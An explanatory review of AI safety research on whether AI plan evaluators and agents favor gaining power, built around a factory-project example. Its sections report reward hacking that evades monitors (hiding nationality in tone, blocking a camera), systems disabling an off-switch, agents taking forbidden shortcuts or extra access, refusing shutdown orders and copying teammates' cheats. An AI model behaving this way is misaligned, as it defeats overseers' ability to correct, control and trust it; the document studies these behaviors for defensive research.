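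| Plan | Chance of a factory if the company wants one | Chance of no factory if it doesn't | Company's power in bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 0.81 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Reserve | 0.90 | 1 | 0.86 |
| Lock-in | 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.29 |

The reserve plan now wins. Its spare supplies raise its score because they help the company get a factory, and the fees lower the lock-in plan's score because they stop the company from changing its mind. A plan also gains nothing by provoking a cancellation, as it could when a cancelled project simply counted as a success. A plan that always ended in cancellation would score zero bits.

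The calculation needs a list of possible goals and a forecast for each. That is easy with two goals, but for a real company the choice of goals could change the ranking. Heitzig and Potham warn that errors in the system's model of the world or of people could lead to "wishful thinking", and they want independent teams to try to break the approach.

When several people are involved, Heitzig and Potham combine their power as

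−log₂ (sum over people of 2^(−ξ × power))

where a larger ξ gives more weight to the people with the least power. With ξ at 1, taking away one person's last choice between two options can't be made up for by giving any amount of power to one other person who already had such a choice.

The formula still allows one party's gain in power to offset another's loss. Suppose a contractor starts with no choices, and the lock-in plan gives the contractor four sure options. With ξ at 1, total power then rises, even though the company's falls from 0.86 bits to −0.29. That might be fair in some cases, but a company that wanted to stay free to cancel would have to give its own power extra weight.

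Experiments so far are small. Heitzig and Potham's *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), an earlier version of the proposal, describes a test with a simulated robot and a person in a grid. A locked door stood between the person and the place they wanted to reach, and the robot didn't know where that place was. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way.

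The 2026 paper works out what such a system would do in other simple situations. It would ask people to confirm important orders, because they sometimes give one by mistake. It would usually let people pause it. In most of the cases the paper considers, though, it would disable a button that destroys it, since people would permanently lose its help. It might also gain more power than it gives. For example, an AI system that did research and shared everything it found could end up with results that only it understood.

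So an objective designed to increase human power can still lead to a system that people can't get rid of. For the same reason, a plan evaluator in a pipeline could favor a plan that makes a useful executor hard to replace. Heitzig and Potham aren't sure these effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase human power as the formula measures it. But the effects could still be harmful if the formula has left something out, which is why they recommend against maximizing it fully.

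### Limiting the tools an agent can use

Experiments with language models already use a simpler measure of power. *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's power in a given state as the set of tools available to it. The system runs on the server that supplies the tools, so it can limit power directly instead of penalizing it. MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI agents to outside tools and data.

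When the agent asks to use a tool, SafeMCP predicts the resulting state. If that state is unsafe, SafeMCP blocks the request. If the state is acceptable but would put dangerous actions within reach, it allows the request and removes the dangerous tools from the list the agent sees next. In one example, an agent with administrator access might turn off a firewall to make its job easier. Without a tool for doing that, it opens only the ports it needs.

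The predictions come from a model with 8 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues first trained it to predict the results of tool use and to spot unsafe steps. In later training, they rewarded it for removing the right tools and penalized it for leaving a dangerous tool in place or removing a safe one.

They also built a test, PowerSeeking Bench, with 112 prompts and 80 simulated tools. The agent's instructions put efficiency ahead of safety, and the task contains an obstacle, such as a denied permission, that the agent can get around by gaining more access. A run counts as safe if the agent takes none of the listed risky actions, and as useful if it follows an approved course, which can include reporting the obstacle or asking a person for authorization. The table gives the percentage of safe runs, then the percentage of useful runs.

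| Defense | GPT-4o mini | Gemini Flash | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 37 / 17 | 57 / 12 | 50 / 13 |
| Safiron | 67 / 16 | 70 / 12 | 60 / 6 |
| AgentMonitor | 75 / 22 | 74 / 20 | 73 / 19 |
| NeMoGuard | 75 / 12 | 84 / 22 | 77 / 8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 78 / 13 | 76 / 9 | 69 / 4 |
| ChainGuard | 94 / 11 | 95 / 22 | 96 / 6 |
| Qwen3Guard | 100 / 5 | 100 / 7 | 100 / 0 |
| SafeMCP | 92 / 35 | 97 / 29 | 88 / 19 |

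Qwen3Guard was the safest with all three agents, but it stopped nearly everything. SafeMCP was the most useful with two agents and tied for most useful with the third, and it was much safer than no defense. With GPT-4o mini, about nine of the 112 runs still included a risky action.

Usefulness rose partly because the test counts reporting an obstacle as useful, and an agent that can't force its way past an obstacle is more likely to report it. On ToolEmu, a separate test of accidental harm, the filter made agents safer but less useful. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, safety rose from 63% to 94% and usefulness fell from 54% to 42%. All of the agents tested are much weaker than current ones, which might find new ways around a missing tool.

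With SafeMCP, an agent had an average safety score of 78% on a benchmark SafeMCP hadn't trained on, compared with 31% for the same agent without a defense. Wang and colleagues still list transfer to new domains as a limitation, along with the difficulty of predicting what will happen in complex environments.

In the factory example, a list of tools is not a good measure of power, because a purchasing agent can use the same contract-signing tool to order transformers and to commit the company to a $60 million termination fee. Removing the tool would stop the project. If the tool stays, SafeMCP has to judge each contract as the agent tries to sign it, and it would block the one with the fee only if it had been trained to treat a company that can't afford to cancel as an unsafe state.

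## Judging steps and rules instead of outcomes

SafeMCP blocks a contract because of the state it leads to. An evaluator could also judge the contract itself and reject a huge termination fee, however much the fee improves the forecast.

Turner and Tadepalli give a reason to try judging steps and rules instead of outcomes. They list three cases in which their theorems about retargetable procedures either don't apply or aren't worrying: the AI system shares human interests, its choices aren't retargetable, or permuting its criterion redirects its actions but not the final outcomes. They call this last kind of retargetability "less concerning, but also less practically useful."

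In the example of the empty site, a criterion that scores the finished site leads to a line of credit under 91% of its permutations, because most of the possible uses are factories that need one. If the criterion scores only the first step, which is either arranging credit or building with the cash in hand, it leads to credit under one of its two permutations, regardless of the number of factories. But this criterion doesn't distinguish a bakery from a steel mill. A customer who wants a bakery needs somebody to work out which steps lead to one and score those steps highly, so the score again depends on a forecast of outcomes.

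### Approval of each step

In 2014, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed an agent that takes whichever action its overseer would rate highest. *Approval directed agents*, a version of the proposal on the AI alignment website Arbital, calls the agent Arthur and the overseer Hugh. Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate each action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Because Hugh rarely has to rate anything in practice, the imagined Hugh can have hours to think about each small decision, with help from assistants and powerful computers.

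Arthur acts only on what looks good to both him and Hugh, so whichever of them is less capable limits the quality of the decisions. In chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. In return, Christiano expects mistakes to do less damage. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur will behave half-heartedly and somebody will probably notice, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem.

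The ratings have to reflect what is at stake. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, Arthur will drive across, because crossing is 99% likely to be the best action. Hugh needs to rate a fatal crossing far below an unnecessary detour. The factory's termination fees are similar, since they do no harm in the 95% of cases where the company never wants to cancel.

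Google DeepMind researchers later developed a training method along these lines. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, wanted to prevent *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. They were mainly concerned with hacks that take several steps, where no single step would earn the reward alone. MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", and myopic here means short-sighted. The change to ordinary reinforcement learning is small:

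ordinary score of an action = immediate reward + expected later rewards

MONA score of an action = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer can consider effects years ahead, but has to give the approval without seeing what the action leads to. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its current state, reward and approval, but not later ones, while an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence all of them. A MONA agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the action under review.

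### Three tests of MONA

In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model graded the test cases for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial test cases that its code could pass easily. It earned a high reward, but its code did badly on separate, good tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward and wrote better code.

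The second experiment used invented loan applications. The model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. In this data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.

With ordinary training, the model learned to signal the applicant's nationality through its tone. It described the same finances favorably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, and the monitor didn't catch this. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, the model's performance dropped sharply. The MONA model performed about as well as a model can without using nationality, and the same change had almost no effect on it.

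In the third experiment, an agent in a small grid world had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it saw a box go in, so an agent that blocked the camera could score with two boxes. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block it, but the MONA agent didn't. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, agents had to plan further ahead to do the task well, but some planning distances still gave good results without any blocking.

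The protection failed when the approval depended on results. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model make the final decision and used that decision as the approval. The model being trained went back to hiding nationality in its tone, because the fixed copy responded to the hint.

MONA also rules out good strategies that the overseer can't recognize in advance. When the program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol, it made a brilliant move that top players at first took for a blunder. No human overseer would have approved it. Partly for this reason, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, which they thought posed little enough risk that developers could find and fix reward hacks as they appeared.

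### When the approver likes the fees

A proposer usually writes a complete plan at once, which MONA would treat as a single step. MONA would then remove any incentive to use one plan to influence the ratings of later ones, but it would do nothing about a trick inside the plan. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately, so the company might ask for one contract at a time.

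Suppose the approver rates each contract by how much it raises the chance of opening on time. It rates the spare supplies 0.0855 and the termination fees 0.045. Both are improvements, so the system takes both steps and arrives at the lock-in plan. The approver has followed MONA's rule, since it predicted the outcome without seeing it.

Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of producing approval by safety and discuss a similar failure. In the safest, overseers ask whether an action would help them finish the task themselves. In the next safest, they predict how useful the action will be to the agent. A riskier option is to delegate that prediction, for example to a prediction market. In the loan experiment, traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward and push up the approval, while the overseer remains unaware of the trick. At the unsafe end of the list, the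 overseer waits for the actual result, which turns MONA back into ordinary reinforcement learning.

The company's managers could approve the contracts themselves. If they value the freedom to cancel at 0.20, as in an earlier example, they will rate the fees at 0.045 − 0.20, or −0.155, and prefer the reserve plan. If they recognize what the fees do only with probability p, the average rating is 0.045 − 0.20p, which is still negative when p is above 22.5%. However, a proposer trained on these ratings could learn to word the fees so that the managers miss their effect, which would be a single-step reward hack that MONA does not prevent.

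Approving steps can resemble scoring outcomes, because an approver who wants a competent system has to reward steps that lead to good results, and gaining power often does. The best argument for a difference is that approval makes someone look at the step itself. A manager who approves contracts has to look at the fees before anyone signs, but might never hear about them if she only rewarded finished factories. A long series of dangerous steps would also need a mistaken approval at every stage, which is reassuring if the mistakes are unrelated. But a manager who cares too much about finishing on time will make the same mistake about every contract.

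There is also some doubt about what kind of system the training would produce. Christiano thinks the most important open question is whether people can build an intelligent approval-directed agent without giving it internal goals. For instance, Arthur might pursue its own goals while predicting Hugh's ratings. Farquhar and colleagues similarly concede that although MONA removes one incentive for long-term reward hacking, a model might still do it for some other reason.

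### Rules that come before the task

The company could instead forbid certain steps, or rank its criteria so that no predicted benefit can justify those steps. AI safety researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it doesn't resist when authorized people change its goals or constraints. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) designed a safety layer that makes a utility-maximizing agent corrigible. The layer gives the agent an incentive to protect it, although hostile forces may still be strong enough to break it.

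In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) replaces the usual single reward with five objectives: deference to people, preserving their access to the off-switch, truthfulness, low impact, and the task itself. They are weighted so that gains on a lower-ranked objective can never make up for a loss on a higher-ranked one. For example, if the task score runs from 0 to 1, and switch access scores 1 if people keep it and 0 if they lose it, weighting access twice as heavily as the task is enough.

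In the factory example, the lock-in plan loses once the evaluator recognizes that the fees take away the company's ability to cancel. The direct and reserve plans both preserve that ability. If the evaluator then compares those two by their chance of success, the reserve plan wins by 0.855 to 0.7695.

But low impact comes before the task in Nayebi's list. Nayebi bases this objective on attainable utility preservation, which gave the direct plan a penalty of 0.10 and the reserve plan a penalty of 0.30 in the earlier bakery and warehouse example. Ranking strictly by these penalties would put doing nothing first, the direct plan second, and the reserve plan last.

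The company could avoid this by treating all penalties up to 0.30 as equally acceptable, and the reserve plan would win again. Nayebi also proves that, under the paper's assumptions, the ranked system still gives people a net benefit, so ranking safety first doesn't have to mean doing nothing. The company would need to choose its penalty limit carefully to get a similar result.

Small errors can matter a lot under a strict ranking. If the evaluator measures access to the switch finely enough that a difference of 0.01 is meaningful, the weight on access has to be more than 100, and an error of 0.01 will outweigh the entire range of the task score. Nayebi's main theorem bounds the probability that the system violates any of the safety properties, even if it learns each objective imperfectly and plans imperfectly. The bound holds for agents that act over many steps and create other agents.

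The guarantee doesn't extend to an agent that an attacker has modified. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can tell whether such an agent will ever stop being corrigible. Such a procedure would also solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given computer program will eventually stop, and that is known to be impossible. Corrigibility can be checked efficiently over a limited period, which is a reason to prefer executors that run for a fixed time.

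### No preference about when the project ends

Ranked criteria work only if the evaluator can recognize a threat to the off-switch. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes an approach that relies less on this ability. He suggests training agents to have "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", or POST. A trajectory is one way an agent's whole existence could go, and its length is the time until shutdown. A POST agent can prefer one trajectory to another of the same length but has no preference between trajectories of different lengths.

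Thornley defines preference by behavior. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses that option, and has no preference if it chooses between them at random. For example, Thornley might always choose mint ice cream with chocolate chips over plain mint, but choose at random between pistachio and either kind of mint. Similarly, no improvement is large enough to make a POST agent always choose one trajectory over another of a different length. The proposal therefore gets around some earlier theorems about shutdown, in which even a slight improvement to a longer trajectory can give an otherwise indifferent agent a reason to resist.

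For agents that don't know how long they will run, Thornley adds further conditions and derives a rule called *Neutrality+*. The rule applies to options that have the same set of possible shutdown times. For each option, the agent calculates the expected utility given shutdown at each possible time. It adds up these values without weighting them by how likely each time is, then picks the option with the highest total. The agent therefore behaves as if it could not affect its chance of being shut down. Thornley argues that even an agent that only wanted paperclips would then allow people to shut it down, because it wouldn't give up anything to make a later shutdown more likely.

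We can apply this rule to the factory by treating a cancellation as the project's shutdown. Suppose the termination fees leave a 0.1% chance of cancellation, so that every plan could end with or without one. If the company doesn't cancel, the direct plan has a 0.81 chance of success and the other two have a 0.90 chance. If it does cancel, all three score zero. The reserve and lock-in plans therefore tie at 0.90. The lock-in plan loses its advantage, which came entirely from making cancellation less likely. If the fees cost anything to arrange, the reserve plan scores higher.

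The reserve plan wins by more if the criterion counts the company's money. Suppose paying the fee is as bad as losing 0.20 from the score.

| Plan | Score if not cancelled | Score if cancelled | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Reserve | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Lock-in | 0.90 | −0.20 | 0.70 |

An ordinary forecast would multiply the 0.20 loss by the 0.1% chance that the company cancels, reducing it to 0.0002. Neutrality+ counts the loss in full, so the plan gets no benefit from a fee so large that it will almost certainly never be paid.

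A neutral evaluator can still choose a lock-in plan. If the contractors offered faster service in return for the fees, and this raised the chance of success from 0.90 to 0.91, the evaluator would choose the lock-in plan unless its criterion also counted the cost of the fees. If the fees made cancellation impossible, the two plans would no longer have the same possible lengths. An evaluator that has preferences only between options of the same length would then choose between them at random.

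Some philosophers argue that agents with gaps in their preferences can make a series of trades that each seem acceptable and end up paying for something they could have had for free. Such an agent might fill the gaps to protect itself, and so stop being neutral about shutdown. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid the bad trades by making a plan and sticking to it. A pipeline that selects complete plans already does something similar.

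### Training agents to be neutral

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested a way to train POST agents. Their agents collected coins in small grids, each with a button that delayed shutdown. An agent played the same grid many times and earned less for repeatedly choosing the same length. The reward for a coin of value c was

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where i is the number of the current run, a is how many times the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could collect in that time. Cullen and colleagues set λ to 0.9 for the grid agents. If there are two lengths and the agent has chosen the longer one in its first four runs, choosing it again multiplies the reward by 0.81. Choosing the shorter one multiplies the reward by about 1.23. The agent can't remember its earlier runs, so it can't deliberately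 alternate. Its best strategy is to choose a length at random and then collect as much as possible in that time.

The researchers measured usefulness as the share of available coins the agent collected, given the length it chose, and neutrality as the randomness of that choice. With two lengths, an even split scores 1 for neutrality and a 79–21 split scores about 0.75. Agents trained with two standard algorithms scored 0.74 and 0.75 for usefulness and 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality on grids they hadn't seen in training. They were 11% and 18% more useful than agents trained with an ordinary reward, perhaps because choosing at random made them less likely to overfit to the training grids.

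Cullen and colleagues also trained a language model, which scored 1.0 for usefulness and 0.96 for neutrality. But the model only had to answer multiple-choice questions about a described grid, with options such as pressing the button and collecting the larger coin. That is much easier than staying neutral through a long project, and the researchers call more realistic experiments a priority. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a method that could help. It inserts a shutdown request into a recorded run of an AI agent, lets the agent check that the request is valid, and tests whether the agent stops.

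Thorstad objects that POST has a high "safety tax", meaning it gives up too much performance for safety. In one of his examples, a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button. An ordinary agent learns to press it and collect more coins. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, and would do so even if the extra time were worth a thousand coins. It still counts as fully useful, because its usefulness is measured only against what it could have collected in the time it chose.

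Thorstad compares this to a bad argument for not paying taxes, in which you shouldn't pay because you will be better off having kept the money whether or not you go to jail. The argument is bad because paying makes jail less likely. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the total number of coins would be closer to what people ordinarily mean by usefulness, but rewarding that would teach agents to prefer longer runs.

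The factory would also lose some performance this way. Suppose monthly progress reports would keep the managers happy and cut the risk of cancellation from 5% to 1%, but would take time and lower the chance of success without cancellation from 0.90 to 0.89. The reports would raise the ordinary forecast for the reserve plan from 0.855 to about 0.881. A neutral evaluator would still leave them out, because it gives a plan no credit for avoiding cancellation, even through good work. The company could ask for the reports itself, but only if it thought of them.

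Thornley presents POST as a third line of defense, in case developers fail to make agents that do what people want or that are reliably averse to resisting shutdown. Whether POST is worth its drawbacks therefore depends on how likely those failures are. Thorstad thinks the argument that such failures would be catastrophic is weak.

### Gaps, strictness and steps that add up

A rule against termination fees doesn't cover a project board that has to consent to cancellation. A neutral evaluator handles the board better because it gives no credit for preventing cancellation, however it is done. But it would still reward a plan for taking another division's spare transformers, since those help the factory no matter when the project ends. Managers who approve each step could object to both the board and the taking of the transformers, if they notice. Thornley accepts that POST is narrow and considers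 this part of its appeal, since a simple condition should be easier to train than one that depends on everything people might count as resistance.

Making a rule broader creates the opposite problem. Nearly every contract, including the direct plan's orders for machines, makes a project a little more expensive to cancel. If the company ranked avoiding any loss of freedom above completing the task, the winning plan would include no contracts and no factory. A limit is more practical. For instance, the company could require that it can always cancel the project for less than $1 million. This limit has to apply to the whole project because small commitments can add up, as they did with the ten contracts that each passed the Guardrail.

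A manager who approves each step separately could also approve the project board. The manager might rate the board's power of consent at 0.01 because it prevents rash decisions, and rate appointing contractors to the board at another 0.01 because the contractors know the work.

Here each step looks good on its own, so the agent can take both even if MONA's training gives it no reason to take the first in order to set up the second. A selection rule that adds up the ratings of the steps in each complete plan would also favor a plan with both steps over one with neither.

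As with the Guardrail, a manager who remembered the earlier contracts or saw the whole plan could notice the contracts' combined effect, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that very large steps are also hard to evaluate. The company could approve the contracts one at a time and, before signing each one, ask a separate reviewer only who could stop the company from cancelling it and how much cancelling would cost.

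## What tests of AI models show

Researchers could test the thesis directly by having an evaluator score two versions of a plan, only one of which gains extra resources or freedom from oversight. No published experiment seems to do this. Existing tests of evaluators measure related preferences, and most other tests measure what agents do when they can gain power or break a rule.

### Evaluators and stated wishes for power

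In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues published large sets of questions, mostly written by language models, to test which traits AI models express. One set covers the desire for power. A typical question is whether the model would say that it ought to shape politics and the economy to serve its own goals. Kundu, Bai and colleagues wrote in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) that these questions had uncovered power-seeking in what models say.

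Kundu and colleagues used the questions to test evaluators called *preference models*, or reward models, which score other models' answers during training. A preference model that scored "yes" higher than "no" on the question above would teach models to express a wish for power. The researchers compared the scores of risky and harmless answers on nine sets of questions, including sets about power, shutdown and keeping options open.

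Preference models trained on general judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness did clearly worse than one trained on written principles about specific traits, such as the desire for power. Models trained on the single broad principle of doing what is best for humanity did nearly as well as the one trained on specific principles, but only at the largest size, 175 billion parameters. At 52 billion parameters, the model trained on specific principles recognized a stated desire for power reasonably well but did worse on most of the other test sets, including those about keeping options open.

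These tests measure what a model says it wants. An evaluator could reliably mark down the statement "I want power" and still give the highest score to a plan that creates lock-in through a supply contract with a termination fee, because the contract doesn't state a desire for power.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that reward models had preferences nobody had deliberately trained. They had ten reward models score one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Models built on Meta's Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than models built on Google's Gemma did, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. In one comparison, the same developer had trained a Llama-based model and a Gemma-based model on the same human preferences,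 yet one ranked "freedom" highest and the other "love".

A panel of evaluators built on the same base model could therefore share a preference. But a preference for the word "success" does not show that an evaluator would favor a plan that gains power.

### Evaluators that compare complete runs

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents Plan-RewardBench, which may be the closest existing test of how evaluators judge plans. It contains 1,171 pairs of recorded runs by AI agents. Both runs in a pair attempt the same task with the same tools, and the evaluator picks the better one. The best evaluator was right about 70% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

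Some of the evaluators' mistakes would matter in a pipeline. When a task needed no tools, evaluators often preferred an agent that used them over one that answered directly, a preference that Wang, Hu and colleagues call "effort bias". When a user changed a request partway through, weaker evaluators often rewarded an agent for completing the original plan. Evaluators also tended to overlook a safety violation at the end of a long series of harmless steps. Several evaluators did worse than guessing on the longest runs.

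An evaluator with these faults might favor the reserve plan because it looks thorough, or miss a termination fee late in a long contract. But an unnecessary tool call isn't a gain in power, and the benchmark has no pairs that would distinguish the two.

Tests of bias in AI judges have the same gap. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) covers 12 biases, including a preference for longer answers, and finds that even strong judges have several of them. None of the 12 involves gaining resources or power.

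### Game agents trained only for points

In 2023, Alexander Pan and colleagues released MACHIAVELLI, the set of 134 text adventure games that Overman and Bayati later used to test their adjustable penalty. Labels in the games show how each action affects the player's power. Power here includes physical energy, money, social influence and influence over other characters' well-being. According to *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of research on deceptive AI, Pan and colleagues found that agents trained without ethical limits were the best at achieving their goals and also behaved unethically most often.

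*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports figures for power in ten of the games. Its tests used single agents, some with a separate scoring model that discouraged harmful actions.

| Agent | Share of available points | Power (random choices = 100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random choices | 12% | 100 |
| Trained for points | 30% | 164 |
| Trained for points, with a penalty for harm and power | 28% | 106 |
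| Trained for points, then steered away from power during play | 16% | 96 |
| Llama 2 language model, not trained on the games | 13% | 101 |

Training rewarded the second agent only for points, yet its power score was 64% higher than that of random play. This result, from ten games with different goals, is some of the best evidence that a criterion can favor power without mentioning it. However, people wrote these games, and many stories reward a player for becoming rich or influential. The researchers also chose games with many ethical violations.

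Most of the extra power wasn't necessary for a high score. The penalty during training removed about 90% of it and reduced the improvement in points over random play by only about 11%. Steering the trained agent during play removed all of the extra power but lost about 80% of the improvement. The two methods differ in several ways, but the penalty may have reduced the score less because an agent trained with it can learn other ways to earn points. A pipeline that penalizes power only when it scores finished plans depends on its proposer already writing good plans that don't need much power.

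### What language models propose

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) introduced InstrumentalEval, a benchmark of 76 tasks covering shutdown evasion, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behavior, deception, and pretending to share people's aims. A model writes a response to each task, and an AI judge decides whether the response contains the behavior being tested. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) uses the same benchmark and counts a response if it proposes or endorses such behavior. The benchmark tests a single model, and because nobody carries out the responses, it is closer to a test of a proposer than of an evaluator.

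*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) measured instrumental behavior in one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at several stages of its training. The behavior appeared in 25% of responses after the model had learned from example answers, and in 38% after training on preferences between answers. During reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the rate peaked at 46% and then fell to 12% in the finished model. In a larger version of the model, the rate was 36% after learning from examples and 22% at the end of training.

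Reinforcement learning therefore didn't steadily increase this behavior, at least in one family of models. The exact rates are uncertain because two AI judges agreed on only 69% of the responses on average, and 55% near the peak. The tasks also aren't typical requests, since by the researchers' count 41 of the 76 use openly harmful language and 44 present people as obstacles. A proposer might show this behavior much less often when a customer just wants a factory. The rise and fall during training suggests that testers should measure the exact version of the proposer that a pipeline will use.

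### What single agents do on ordinary work

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested seven models on more realistic work, with each model acting as a single agent maintaining a Linux computer. The models could complete every task without gaining extra power, but some tasks gave them a chance to gain it. For example, a model setting up remote access could also give itself a permanent login. An AI judge flagged power-seeking in 51 of 2,800 tasks, and human reviewers agreed on 40 of those, or 1.4% of all tasks.

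The corrected rates ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini often began the next task on the list without being told to, which Azarm and colleagues think was partly hallucination rather than strategy. Threatening to terminate the model if it failed too many tests didn't raise the overall rate. The rate was higher for longer tasks, at 8.7% for those that took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% for those that took five or fewer. To check the judge, the researchers told one model to gain privileges and resist termination, and the judge flagged all 40 of its runs.

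These figures exclude refusals to stop. During the runs, the researchers sent the model security alerts that included the correct code and ordered it to abandon its task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of the alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of its runs. Both models questioned whether the alerts were genuine, and refusing a fake order would have been reasonable.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, notes that experiments sometimes use refusal to shut down as a proxy for power-seeking. Counting refusals this way would have given Claude Opus 4.6 a power-seeking rate far above its corrected rate of 1.0%.

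In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) varied the reasons for taking a forbidden shortcut. In one of their seven tasks, an agent had to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall. It could request more money through the official process or take another team's credits without approval. Ten models, each working as a single agent, took a forbidden shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these cases.

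The rate rose by 15.7 percentage points when the researchers blocked the official route, leaving the shortcut as the only way to finish. Telling the agent that success was critical had no comparable effect. These agents seem to have broken the rule mainly when they couldn't finish otherwise. A procedure that always picks the highest-scoring plan would choose one that breaks the rule even for a small gain in score, unless the scoring criterion also penalizes breaking it.

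Stronger models have taken more serious risks to complete a task. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models, each working alone, broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected. Anthropic concluded that the models were reckless and tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. It did not find that they had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight.

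The incidents show that a model can gain access it shouldn't have just by pursuing its task. They don't show how often this would happen in ordinary work, because the exercises were about breaking into systems. Anthropic also found that some of its new monitors, which read a model's reasoning, would have missed the most serious incident because they accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. An evaluator that reads a proposer's reasons along with its plan could make a similar mistake.

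### Agents in groups

Low rates for single agents may not carry over to groups. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied cheating, which is different from gaining power. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test, and it could pass that test only by writing code that its instructions forbade. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

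Some agents cheated without seeing an example. When Vaid told agents working alone that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who weren't told this. Telling a proposer how the selection rule works might similarly change what it proposes.

Rejecting the cheats did little to prevent more cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the shared record also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

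If termination fees spread in the same way, a record of earlier plans with such fees could lead a proposer to include them more often, even if the evaluator had rejected those plans. Clearing the record might help. When a new agent took over a second problem with only written notes from an agent that had seen an accepted cheat, it cheated 39% of the time, not much more than the 32% among agents whose first problem had an empty record. The model also matters, since Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

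Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested whole systems by giving 12 jobs to a single model and to a team of agents running on the same model. The team was a consultancy writing business proposals in ten jobs and developed software in the other two. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than the single models on business goals and worse on ethics. On scales from 0 to 1, the consultancy scored 0.55 higher than the single model on business and 0.48 lower on ethics. Single models refused more often, but this explained only about a fifth of the difference in ethics.

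Shen and colleagues trace the problem partly to dividing up the work. Agents with narrow jobs tended to ignore ethical limits that weren't in their own instructions. Some agents raised concerns, but the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In the software teams, reviewers often approved work without checking it carefully. The factory's executors might likewise assume that somebody else has checked the whole plan.

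The difference between teams and single models varied by model. With Claude Opus 4.5, the consultancy's disadvantage on ethics shrank from 0.48 to about 0.05, though it was still 0.14 in a job recommending news articles. The OpenAI models showed no consistent difference.

This study measured compliance with a developer's ethical guidelines, not power. The teams also didn't write many complete plans and keep the one with the highest score, so the study doesn't test the effect of selecting among plans.

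### The missing experiment

An experiment on evaluators could start with several hundred ordinary requests and a workable plan for each. Researchers would then write three versions of every plan, each with one extra step:

- a step that gains power, such as a larger line of credit or a contract that makes the project hard to cancel
- a step of the same length that gains nothing, such as a second progress newsletter
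- a step that improves the chance of success as much as the first one does without adding power, such as more testing.

The newsletter is included because evaluators may favor longer plans or more effort. The extra testing would show whether an evaluator favors power itself or only the improvement it brings. Several raters who don't know the scores should judge whether the first step goes beyond what the request requires.

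Several evaluators from different model families would score every version on many criteria, such as speed, cost, quality, public benefit, chance of success and how easily the customer could change course. People who don't know the purpose of the experiment should write the criteria, ideally from real requests, because researchers could otherwise get almost any answer by choosing criteria that reward or penalize control. The plans should also state what each extra step costs.

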